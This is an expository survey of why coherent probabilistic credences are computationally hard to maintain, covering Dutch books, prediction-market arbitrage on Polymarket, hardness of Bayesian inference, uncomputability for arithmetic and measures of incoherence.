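A bettor who can choose the questions has a further advantage. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, give an example based on factoring. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 is easy, but recovering the two factors takes much more work, and they consider it infeasible for numbers of 1,000 digits. They imagine a contract that names such a number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of its factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two primes can value the contract about as well as anyone can forecast unemployment, while a buyer who cannot factor the number does not know how much to pay.

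The seller of this contract knows more than the buyer but has no guaranteed profit, because unemployment is still uncertain. A small change turns the trick into a true Dutch book. Suppose the bettor publishes the product of two secret primes and asks for the agent's credence that the tenth binary digit of the smaller prime is a 1. A sensible agent says ½. Suppose the bettor knows that the digit is a 1, and buys a ticket from the agent for $0.50 that pays $1 if it is. Long multiplication can be written as a very long list of short clauses about binary digits, and the agent is certain of each clause because the clauses only define the two primes. The bettor therefore also sells the agent a ticket on each clause for $1, which pays $1 if the clause is true. If all the clauses are true, the digit is a 1 and the bettor makes $0.50. If any clause is false, the bettor keeps at least $1 from the clause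 tickets and loses at most $0.50 on the digit.

The bettor only had to multiply two primes, while the agent would have had to factor the product to avoid the loss. The bettor can also reveal the primes afterwards as a short proof that the agent was incoherent, so incoherence can be very hard to find even when it is easy to prove.

The main result of Arora and colleagues concerns more realistic products, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are claims on the income from a pool of many loans. In their model, a bank holds many classes of loans and knows which classes are "lemons" that will never pay. Each CDO pools loans from different classes and pays out unless unusually many of them default. If the bank forms the pools at random, the lemons are spread thinly and barely reduce the total value. But the bank can put just enough extra lemons in some pools to make those CDOs much more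 likely to fail.

All buyers can see which loans are in which pool. A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering by examining every possible set of lemon classes. For a real buyer, detecting it amounts to finding an unusually dense cluster of connections hidden in a large random graph, a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. A shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* notes that assuming this intractability is more specialised than assuming P ≠ NP. An honest bank, in turn, seems to have no simple way to prove that such a cluster is absent.

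This is not a Dutch book, because the bank's advantage starts with a fact about the loans that the buyer doesn't know. The buyer's credences may also be coherent, and a tampered CDO may still happen to pay. Yet the loss results from limited computation, since a buyer with unlimited computing power would have avoided it. The argument is theoretical, and Arora and colleagues warn that it may be hard to test against historical data, partly because there is no public record of firms' derivative trades. They also show that, at least in their simple setting, derivatives can be designed to resist this kind of tampering. An agent that can refuse badly designed bets is therefore safer than one that must quote a price for anything.

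### Markets in logically related bets

Computer scientists have studied the bettor's problem most directly in markets where people can bet on compound sentences. *Betting Boolean-Style* (Fortnow, Kilian et al., 2003) considers an auctioneer who collects such bids and wants to match them without risk. One trader might offer 30 cents each for three tickets on "A and (not-B or C)", while another offers to sell six tickets on A at 55 cents each, with a refund if C is false. Finding trades on which the auctioneer cannot lose money is the same as finding a Dutch book against the bidders as a group. Each bidder may be coherent, since the inconsistency can come from differences between bidders' prices.

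If bidders will accept any fraction of the quantity they ask for, deciding whether a match exists is coNP-complete. If they insist on all or nothing, the auctioneer must choose which bids to accept and then check the choice against every world. This puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. The fractional version becomes easy when the number of basic events grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, because there are then few enough worlds to check one by one. Fortnow and colleagues caution that these are worst-case results. Computing probabilities in a network of connected events is even harder in the worst case, but commercial programs for it work reasonably well in many applications.

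An auctioneer who only matches bids may find no trades at all if bidders are spread over too many sentences. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule avoids this by using an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for every bet. If traders hold q_ω tickets that pay $1 in world ω, the price of one more is

p_ω = e^(q_ω/b) / Σ_τ e^(q_τ/b),

where the sum runs over all worlds τ and the constant b controls how quickly prices move. The price of a sentence is the total for the worlds where it is true, so the market maker is always coherent. Its greatest possible loss is b times the natural logarithm of the number of worlds, which is only about 208b for 300 basic sentences.

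Computing the prices is the hard part. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that it is #P-hard for bets on clauses with two literals, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. To see why, suppose traders buy very many tickets on each of several clauses. Nearly all the probability moves to the worlds where every clause is true, and the price of a further sentence is then close to the proportion of those worlds in which it is true. One can calculate from a series of such prices how many worlds satisfy all the clauses. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to another pricing rule for the same kind of bet.

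In some betting on horse races, the bettor has an easier computation than the agent setting the prices. If people may bet only that a given horse finishes in a given position, bids can be matched in polynomial time. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, a full table of credences in these sentences is coherent whenever every row and every column adds up to 1, which is easy to check. But Chen and colleagues show that pricing the same bets by Hanson's rule is #P-hard. An agent that updates its prices this way after every trade therefore needs far more computation than a bettor who looks for mistakes in a list of prices. The bettor's advantage depends on which bets are allowed, since matching bids is NP-hard when people bet that one horse beats another.

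### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people trade "yes" tickets, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Different traders set the prices, and nothing guarantees that those prices are coherent. Arbitrage means making a risk-free profit from inconsistent prices. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) looks for arbitrage in 17,218 outcomes on which betting ended between April 2024 and April 2025, and estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from three kinds of inconsistency.

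| Inconsistency | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one outcome do not add up to $1 | $10.6 million |
| "Yes" prices for all the outcomes of one event do not add up to $1 | $29.0 million |
| Prices in two logically linked markets disagree | about $95,000 |

The most profitable strategy was to buy "no" on every outcome of an event, which brought in $17.3 million. If three candidates have "yes" prices of $0.50, $0.40 and $0.20, the three "no" tickets cost $1.90 in total, and two of them must pay $1 each, for a profit of $0.10. A trader only has to add up a short list of prices to find this opportunity.

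Inconsistencies between markets were much harder to find. Comparing two markets directly requires checking every combination of their outcomes, so Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic that ended on the same day, and reduced each market to its four most heavily traded outcomes plus "any other". They then gave a language model the questions from each pair and asked it to list every combination of answers that could be true together, in effect the possible worlds.

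For markets that ended on the day of the 2024 US election, this meant 46,360 pairs. The model's answers implied that 1,576 were linked. An automatic check left 374 candidates for arbitrage, and the researchers confirmed 13 by hand. Most of the false positives involved weaker links, such as the one between who would win a swing state and who would win the presidency. The largest gain, about $60,000, came from a market about the Republican margin of victory and another about which parties would control the presidency, the Senate and the House.

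The headline total probably overstates guaranteed profit. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) found only $291,424 for the same year under stricter criteria. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases by the same trader within about an hour as parts of one strategy and allowed traders to leave out unlikely outcomes. But a trader who buys "yes" and waits half an hour to buy "no" risks the price moving in between. Gebele and colleagues required complete sets of tickets acquired within ten minutes, or within about ten seconds if the trader used Polymarket's tool for converting "no" tickets. They also left out price differences between "yes" and "no" on a single outcome, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy one as an offer to sell the other.

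They also show that inconsistent prices can persist when the arithmetic is easy. Polymarket lets traders exchange certain sets of "no" tickets for cash and "yes" tickets before the event is decided, but it doesn't offer the reverse exchange. Samples from April and May 2026 contained 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could exploit through the available exchange and 2,098 that would have needed the reverse one. Without the reverse exchange, a trader who wants the guaranteed profit may have to tie up money until the event is over.

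The small profits between markets fit the idea that bettors are less likely to exploit complicated inconsistencies, but computational difficulty is only one possible reason the profits were small. Few pairs of markets were linked closely enough to count, and when their prices disagreed, the maximum profit averaged only around $100 per opportunity. The search also covered only pairs, so it would have missed any inconsistency that appears only when three or more markets are considered together.

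## Staying coherent while learning from evidence

An agent that builds its credences to be coherent from the start never has to check whether they are coherent. The agent that needs the least computation to do this picks a single possible world, such as the one in which every basic sentence is false, and is certain of whatever is true in it. Evaluating a compound sentence in that world takes one pass through the sentence, so the time grows in proportion to the sentence's length.

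The one-world agent is a good reason not to call coherence itself intractable. But its credences aren't connected to evidence, so they are useless as a guide to anything. The computational difficulty returns when the agent must stay coherent while learning from what it observes.

### What a single world leaves out

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditioning. After observing E, the agent's new credence in A is its old credence in "A and E" divided by its old credence in E. In terms of worlds, the agent discards those in which E is false and scales up the weights of the rest so that they add up to 1. If the agent has only one world, an observation either agrees with it and changes nothing, or contradicts it and leaves no worlds.

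The agent could then move to another world. This is easy when every observation concerns one basic sentence, because the agent can switch only that sentence from false to true. It would stay coherent, but it could see smoke and remain certain that there was no fire. Moving is harder when the evidence is a compound sentence. If a reliable source says that every clause in a long list is true, the agent has to find a world where they all hold, which is the satisfiability problem (SAT). Accepting such reports is therefore NP-hard, even for an agent whose credences are all 0 or 1.

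An agent that stores more worlds still runs out of them, only later. Suppose it starts with 300 equally weighted worlds, and each observation rules out about half of those remaining. After eight observations it has about one left, and an observation that contradicts that world leaves it with none.

At the other extreme, an agent could give all 2ⁿ worlds the same weight, as if a fair coin had settled each basic sentence. Any consistent evidence then leaves it with at least one possible world, but it cannot generalise. After learning that 299 of its 300 basic sentences are true, it still has credence ½ in the last one. It also has trouble assigning credences to compound sentences. Its credence in a sentence is the share of worlds in which that sentence is true, and finding this share exactly requires counting worlds. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; full version 1996), Roth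 proved that counting is intractable even for some kinds of sentences whose satisfiability is easy to decide. One example is a list of Horn clauses, which are a kind of if-then rule. An algorithm can decide in linear time whether any world satisfies them all, but counting the worlds that do is intractable. For most such restricted languages, even estimating the count is intractable.

### Exact inference in Bayesian networks

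To learn about fire from smoke, an agent needs a distribution in which sentences depend on one another. A common way to store one compactly is a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each variable, here a basic sentence, has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of a world is the product of one entry from each table:

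Pr[X₁, …, Xₙ] = ∏ᵢ Pr[Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ].

For 300 sentences with at most three parents each, the tables hold at most 2,400 numbers.

With two sentences, learning is simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent has credence 0.1 in flu, and its credence in a fever is 0.8 given flu and 0.02 otherwise. If it observes a fever, it should raise its credence in flu to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 0.82. With 300 connected sentences, the same calculation sums over every combination of truth values for the sentences the agent has not observed.

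Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this calculation, called exact inference, is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this is because a network can encode any SAT problem. For example, a network can have a variable with probability ½ for each of n basic sentences, and a variable for each clause that is true exactly when the clause is. A chain of further variables records whether all the clauses so far are true. The last variable in the chain has probability k/2ⁿ, where k is the number of worlds that satisfy every clause. Determining whether this probability is above zero solves SAT, and calculating it gives the number of solutions. Exact inference, like counting solutions, is #P-complete, and Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, note that people therefore use relaxed versions of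 the problem in practice.

### Approximate inference

An agent rarely needs very precise credences, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that finding even approximate ones is NP-hard. This holds for absolute approximations, which lie within some distance ε of the true probability p, and for relative ones, which lie between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). According to Huggins, randomised algorithms do not avoid this difficulty unless they can solve NP-complete problems quickly, which specialists doubt. The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* states that absolute approximation is hard for any error bound below 0.5, while an agent can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering ½.

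An artificial example shows why even a rough answer can be too hard to compute. A machine sets n switches at random and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, a lamp lights when the switches satisfy a given list of clauses. If the coin lands tails, the lamp lights only when 2n further tosses all land heads, which has probability 2⁻²ⁿ. The agent sees the lamp light and must estimate the probability that the first toss landed heads.

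If no setting of the switches satisfies the clauses, the right credence is 0. If at least one does, the lamp lights after heads with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, and the right credence is at least 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is already above 0.999 when n = 10. An agent that could always get within 0.4 of the right credence could tell the two cases apart and so solve SAT.

When credences only have to be within a fixed distance of the right value, computing them becomes hard only once the agent has to condition on evidence. Before it sees the lamp, the agent can simulate the machine 10,000 times and usually estimate the probability of any outcome to within one percentage point. To condition on the lit lamp, it has to discard every run in which the lamp stays dark, and with 300 switches it may never see a run in which the lamp lights. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in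 Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that it is NP-hard even to decide whether the number of runs needed is finite. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, confirm that a single observation is enough to make the problem hard.

These results matter to cognitive scientists, many of whom model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue that the charge of intractability can't be answered just by saying that the brain approximates the calculation, which is a common reply. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence. Finding this combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or even one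 whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

Modellers may find this hard to believe, since their approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that the algorithms do so only on inputs for which the problem was already tractable. They argue that a modeller who claims tractability has to say which inputs the mind faces and show that the problem is easy for those, though they don't deny that minds approximate. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, raises the separate question of what it means to say that a mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with three possible answers.

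### Restrictions that help

One useful restriction is to networks with low treewidth, whose connections are close to a tree. On these networks, the agent can find exact probabilities in polynomial time. Kwisthout and colleagues report that the restriction also makes finding the most probable explanation tractable. The answers are exact in both cases, but the agent is limited to networks of this kind.

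Another restriction applies to the numbers in the tables. In the flu example, the probability of a fever changes by a factor of 40 depending on whether the patient has flu. Dagum and Luby proved that a randomised algorithm can find a relative approximation in polynomial time if the largest such factor in the network is at most a fixed power of the network's size. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle. In the network that encodes SAT, a clause has probability 1 for some values of its parents and 0 for others, so the factor is infinite.

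This is a problem for an agent that reasons about compound sentences, because the parts of a compound fully determine its truth. The restriction also helps less as observations accumulate. A hundred independent reports, each twice as likely if a clause is true as if it is false, together favour the clause by about 10³⁰ to one, which is again close to determinism.

Whether a restriction on the model helps also depends on the question. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi show in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that keeping the probabilities away from 0 does not make the most probable explanation any easier to approximate. A doctor's model might therefore estimate the probability of each disease well in reasonable time but still be unable to find the most likely combination of diseases.

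### Why no algorithm is coherent about arithmetic

For sentences about arithmetic, nobody can build even an agent that puts all its credence in one world. No algorithm can assign true or false to every sentence about whole numbers, including those with "all" and "some", while making every theorem true. Spreading credence over many worlds doesn't help, because anyone with an algorithm for the credences could use it to pick out a single world.

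Assume that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, is consistent. Suppose an algorithm gives a coherent credence to every sentence of arithmetic, with credence 1 for every theorem. We can then write a program that accepts or rejects sentences as follows.

1. The program lists all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and considers them one at a time.
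2. Let A be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, which has a credence above zero. (At the start A is a tautology, with credence 1.) For the next sentence φ, the credences in "A and φ" and "A and not-φ" must add up to the credence in A, so at least one of them is above zero.
3. If the credence in "A and φ" is above zero, the program accepts φ. Otherwise it rejects φ, which means that it accepts not-φ. The new conjunction again has a credence above zero, so the program can go on to the next sentence.
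4. The accepted sentences never contradict the axioms. If some conjunction A did, not-A would be a theorem with credence 1, and A would have credence 0. For the same reason, the program never rejects a theorem.

The program eventually reaches every sentence, so it computes what logicians call a complete consistent extension of arithmetic. To see that this is impossible, consider a second program, D, which refers to its own text. D runs the first program until that program accepts or rejects the sentence "D outputs 0". If the first program accepts the sentence, D outputs 1, and if it rejects the sentence, D outputs 0.

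D always stops, so Peano arithmetic can prove what D outputs by following its steps. If the first program accepts "D outputs 0", then D outputs 1, and the program has rejected the theorem "D does not output 0". If it rejects "D outputs 0", then D outputs 0, and the program has again rejected a theorem. Both cases contradict step 4, so the algorithm for the credences cannot exist.

The argument does not depend on a time limit, so it would hold even if P equals NP. It also covers an algorithm that only approximates its credences, provided it can make the approximations as close as we like, with a known error bound. The program can then refine its estimates for "A and φ" and "A and not-φ" together until one credence is certain to be above zero, and accept φ or not-φ accordingly. Without a known error bound the argument fails, because the program might never be able to establish that a credence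 is above zero. The argument therefore does not rule out an algorithm whose credences become coherent only in the limit.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, observes that a single mathematical statement poses no computational obstacle, because the best credence in it is its truth value (0 or 1), and some trivial program prints that number. The difficulty arises only for a method that has to handle a whole class of statements. MacFie therefore proposes comparing methods by the quality of their credences and the computing resources they use, and argues that an uncomputable ideal cannot be the right balance between the two.

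Garrabrant and colleagues likewise require a reasoner's method to be computable, and they note that this rules out some serious proposals. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a coherent distribution over logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that year that no algorithm can even approximate it. Their own proposal, logical induction, is a way of setting credences so that no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited gains from them while risking only a bounded loss. It is computable, but its credences become coherent only in the limit, as thinking time grows without bound.

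### Predictions before and after an update

Where conditioning is possible, it also keeps an agent coherent over time. The agent's current credence then equals the average of the credences it might have after its next observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is. Most machine-learning models do not update by exact conditioning, which often takes too much computation, so this equality can fail. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a model's current prediction with the weighted average of its possible next predictions. It uses the total variation distance between them, D, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event.

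Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.6 in rain and is about to read a barometer. The forecaster thinks high and low readings are equally likely, and would move to credence 0.3 after a high reading and 0.7 after a low one. These average 0.5, so D = 0.1. A bettor who knows how the forecaster updates can make a guaranteed profit in three trades. The forecaster starts with $110.

- Before the reading, the bettor sells the forecaster a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, for $60.
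- The bettor also pays the forecaster $50 for a promise to pay, after the reading, whatever price the forecaster then puts on such a ticket. The forecaster now has $100.
- After the reading, the forecaster pays that price, $30 or $70, to settle the promise. The bettor pays the same price to buy a $100 ticket on rain from the forecaster, and the two payments cancel.

The two tickets cancel as well, so the forecaster ends with $100 regardless of the barometer reading and the weather. The loss is one eleventh of the original $110, or about 9.1 per cent. This matches the formula D/(1 + D), which Reason and colleagues derive for the largest share of wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking. Here D = 0.1, and 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091. The formula assumes that the agent must always have enough money to cover the most it could owe on the contracts it has sold, which is $100 in this example.

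Because D is awkward to estimate from a sample of updates, their experiments use the incoherence ratio instead. This is the square of the average shift in the prediction divided by the variance of the updated predictions. For the forecaster, the average shift is 0.1 and the two updated credences each lie 0.2 from their average, so the ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

A model can have a ratio of zero and still be poor. Reason and colleagues call a model "trivially coherent" if its update changes nothing, and a badly mistaken model that conditions exactly is coherent too. The one-world agent also has a ratio of zero, because it expects only observations that will leave its credences unchanged.

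To find out whether incoherence affects decisions, they had models choose which data to collect. A standard method is to estimate how much each candidate dataset would reduce the model's uncertainty about its target. The entropy form of this estimate starts from the uncertainty in the model's current prediction, while the mutual-information form uses the uncertainty in its average future prediction. A third form uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to estimate how far the data would move the current prediction. The three forms always agree for a coherent model.

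The researchers tested nine models, eight of them approximate, on 1,000 artificial classification problems. In each problem, the models chose among ten batches of five data points, and the researchers updated each model on each of the 243 possible labellings of a batch. Three of the approximate models used Laplace approximations, which fit a bell curve around the best-fitting neural network. Bayes by backprop and IVON fit a simple distribution over a network's weights. A deep ensemble averages several networks, and MC dropout averages versions of one network with random units switched off. The incremental transformer neural process (incTNP) is trained on many problems to predict directly from data. The ninth model, the coherent baseline, did exact Bayesian updating over a set of 8,192 random networks.

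| Model | Incoherence ratio | Entropy form disagrees with mutual information | KL form disagrees | Prediction error before update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.171 |
| IVON | 0.0058 | 28% | 1% | 0.366 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 0.0067 | 40% | 1% | 0.310 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.0102 | 80% | 10% | 0.362 |
| incTNP | 0.0103 | 26% | 2% | 0.168 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0181 | 52% | 8% | 0.406 |
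| Laplace, full | 0.0191 | 33% | 4% | 0.270 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.0474 | 38% | 8% | 0.269 |
| MC dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 20% | 0.478 |

Incoherence thus changed the entropy form's choice in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. On average, the changed choices were worse for every approximate model, though for the incTNP the difference was within the margin of error. When the two forms disagreed, the entropy form still made the better choice 37 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

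The loss from a disagreement was almost unrelated to how incoherent the model was. Over all the disagreements, the rank correlation between the loss and the incoherence ratio was 0.01. Across the eight models' averages, the loss had a rank correlation of 0.90 with prediction error and only 0.24 with the incoherence ratio, though eight models is a small sample. The incTNP and Bayes by backprop are about equally incoherent, but Bayes by backprop was less accurate and lost more than eight times as much from a disagreement. The incTNP also predicted about as well as exact conditioning.

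Tests on real data also showed that a more accurate model can be less coherent. On seven of eight datasets, the most accurate model was one of the two versions of TabPFN, which is trained to make predictions from tables. On all five classification datasets, TabPFN's incoherence ratio was at least about ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, which was nearly coherent but generally less accurate.

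Incoherence can still do serious damage when a decision rule relies on coherence. In a simpler experiment, a regression model that ignored correlations between its parameters collected 100 data points one at a time. With the entropy form, its choices were worse than random, but with the mutual-information form they were almost as good as those made with exact conditioning. When the data had little noise, however, the model's uncertainty estimates were badly wrong, and even the mutual-information form did no better than random choice.

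Partial coherence was enough to avoid most of the damage. Reason and colleagues also kept the entropy form and corrected the model's predictions to be coherent with its future updates on a random part of the available data. Correcting for 5 per cent of the data removed 80 per cent of the excess loss, and correcting for 10 per cent removed 95 per cent. They have shown this only in the simple regression setting, and they say that making an accurate model exactly coherent is currently intractable.

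## Approximate coherence and bettors who check only a few sentences at a time

An agent that cannot be fully coherent could aim to be nearly so, since a slight inconsistency costs it little on each bet. Philosophers call this standard approximate coherence. Another weaker standard requires only that a limited bettor, such as one who bets on a few sentences at a time, can find no sure profit against the agent. In the worst case, approximate coherence is as hard to check as full coherence. Limiting the bettor makes checking easier, but can leave large inconsistencies undetected.

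### The degree of incoherence

The profit from a Dutch book is not a measure of incoherence on its own, since a bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit. In the early 2000s Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane therefore measured incoherence by the guaranteed profit relative to the size of the bets. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in sentence i, let wᵢ be 1 if the sentence is true in world w and 0 if it is false, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it. The degree of incoherence is then

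I(p) = max_b min_w Σᵢ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes that add up to at most $1 and counts only the profit in the worst world. If the credences are 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "A or B", the Dutch book of two $1 tickets guarantees a profit of $0.20, or $0.10 per dollar staked.

The same number says how far the credences are from being coherent. If the distance between two lists of credences is the largest difference in any single credence, I(p) equals the distance from p to the nearest coherent list c:

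I(p) = min_c maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ|.

The proof takes three steps.

1. A coherent list is a weighted average of worlds. The bettor's average profit over some worlds cannot be lower than the profit in the worst of them, so the worst coherent list is no worse for the bettor than the worst world. We can therefore let c range over all coherent lists in place of w.
2. The problem is now a game in which the bettor picks b, an opponent picks c, and the bettor receives Σᵢ bᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ). By the minimax theorem of game theory, the value of such a game is the same whichever player moves first.
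3. Let the opponent move first. Once c is fixed, the bettor does best to put the whole dollar on the sentence where cᵢ and pᵢ differ most, and receives exactly that difference. The opponent therefore picks the c whose largest difference is smallest.

In the example, the agent can become coherent by lowering its credence in A to 0.7 and raising its credence in "A or B" to 0.7. No smaller change is enough, because the credence in A is 0.2 higher than the credence in "A or B", so at least one of them must move by 0.1 or more. The distance from coherence is therefore 0.1, the same as the bettor's profit per dollar.

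An error of a given size produces a smaller degree of incoherence when the correction is spread over more sentences. Andrews and Sarkar describe a language model that assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.0334, but the degree of incoherence is only about 0.011 because the correction is spread over three sentences.

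If the bettor may instead stake up to $1 on each sentence, with no limit on the total, the distance changes. In the third step the bettor stakes a full dollar wherever cᵢ and pᵢ differ, and the guaranteed profit is the smallest possible sum of the changes. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger proved this version in 2015, with weights that allow a different limit for each sentence. The choice of limit matters for an agent with many separate faults. If somebody makes the mistake about A and "A or B" on ten unrelated topics, the degree of incoherence is still 0.1, but the sum of the changes rises from 0.2 to 2. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several measures of both kinds and favours one Dutch-book measure together with a distance that corresponds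 to it.

### Why less incoherence is better

Incoherence also makes credences less accurate, which can matter even to an agent who never bets and so might not care about guaranteed losses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an agent's credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Joel Predd and co-authors proved in 2009 that if an incoherent agent moves to the coherent list of credences at the smallest squared distance from its own, its score falls in every world. For the credences 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, that list is again 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7.

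| World | Total squared error before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| A true, B false | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| A false, B true | 1.29 | 1.07 | 0.22 |
| A false, B false | 1.09 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

Dividing each total by three gives the Brier score. The move improves this score in all four worlds, so the agent doesn't need to know which one is actual.

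The reason is geometric. Let c be the point nearest to p in the solid without dents that the coherent lists fill. Seen from c, the direction to p and the direction to any world w must be at least 90 degrees apart. If they were closer together, a short step from c towards w would stay inside the solid and come nearer to p. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

|p − w|² ≥ |p − c|² + |c − w|².

The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance moved, which in the example is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The correction also gives a Dutch book, because by the same inequality a bettor who uses the changes cᵢ − pᵢ as stakes makes at least |p − c|² in every world. In the example, these stakes are −0.1 on A and +0.1 on "A or B", one tenth of those in the original Dutch book.

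An agent that moves only part of the way along the straight line to c also benefits. At the halfway point (0.75, 0.3, 0.65), the squared error is lower than before in all four worlds and the degree of incoherence has fallen to 0.05. Such benefits are central to De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel's case for approximate coherence. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022), they show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make an agent more accurate, given suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes Staffel's later argument that some small move towards coherence is guaranteed both to improve accuracy and to reduce the losses a bettor can force. Konek thinks the argument needs a small adjustment.

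The guarantee covers only certain ways of becoming less incoherent, and an agent can easily choose another. Suppose the agent with credences 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 moves to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7. These are coherent, and no credence has changed by more than 0.1. But if A is true and B is false, the agent has become less accurate. Its squared error rises from 0.29 to 0.34 because it raised its credence in B for no reason. De Bona and Staffel conclude that reducing incoherence and increasing accuracy are compatible but not equivalent aims.

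Bayesian updating can also make an incoherent agent more incoherent, depending on what it observes, as Boris Babic points out in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021). Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.5 in not-E. It has 0.3 in each of "A and E" and "not-A and E", which should add up to 0.5 but add up to 0.6, and it has 0.25 in each of "A and not-E" and "not-A and not-E". Its degree of incoherence is 1/30. If it observes E and divides the first two credences by its credence in E, it ends up with 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and its degree of incoherence triples to 0.1. If it observes not-E instead, it ends up with 0.5 in each and is perfectly coherent. Babic objects that a verdict on how rational the agent is should not depend on such luck. His objection assumes that imperfect agents should update by the usual rule. He defends that assumption as plausible but grants that the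 right rule for them is unclear. An agent that corrected its credences before every update would avoid the problem, if it could find the correction.

The difficulty is finding the correction. A method that could find the nearest coherent list for any credences would also decide whether those credences are coherent, because it would leave them unchanged exactly when they are.

### Measuring incoherence is hard too

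If P differs from NP, no efficient method can give an agent even a rough estimate of its own incoherence in every case. This follows from a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001. The theorem concerns lists of clauses, each joining three literals on different basic sentences. For any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to distinguish the lists that some world satisfies completely from those in which no world satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. This holds even if the method may give any answer on the lists in between.

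This becomes a result about credences if an agent has credence 1 in every clause. If some world satisfies the whole list, the credences are coherent and their degree of incoherence is 0. Otherwise, a bettor can sell the agent a $1 ticket on each clause that pays $1 if the clause is true. With 800 clauses, the bettor collects $800 and pays out at most slightly more than $700. In general, the bettor's profit per dollar staked is at least 1/8 − ε.

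The degree of incoherence is also at most 1/8. A clause with three literals is false in only one of the eight combinations of truth values for its basic sentences, so if every world has the same weight, every clause has probability 7/8. These probabilities are coherent and are at a distance of 1/8 from the agent's credences. It is therefore NP-hard to tell a degree of incoherence of 0 from one of nearly 1/8. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate the degree of incoherence of every list to within 0.06, because such an estimate would separate the two cases.

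This is a limit on measuring incoherence, but an agent can avoid being incoherent about the clauses without measuring anything, by lowering every credence to 7/8. If the agent had good evidence for each clause, however, it disregards that evidence by lowering its credences, and does so unnecessarily when the clauses could all be true together.

The result also does not protect the agent from loss. As with the colouring credences, a bettor can place these bets at no risk without knowing which case holds, and in the second case wins about an eighth of the money staked.

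### The ladder of limited bettors

Bettors who can consider only a few sentences at a time are easier to resist. Credences are locally coherent at level k if they are coherent on every group of up to k sentences taken separately. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy (2026) uses these levels to define degrees of understanding for language models. The mathematics rests on standard results about polytopes, the flat-sided solids that coherent lists of credences form, and Dragonevskiy claims only the translation between those results and limited bettors as new.

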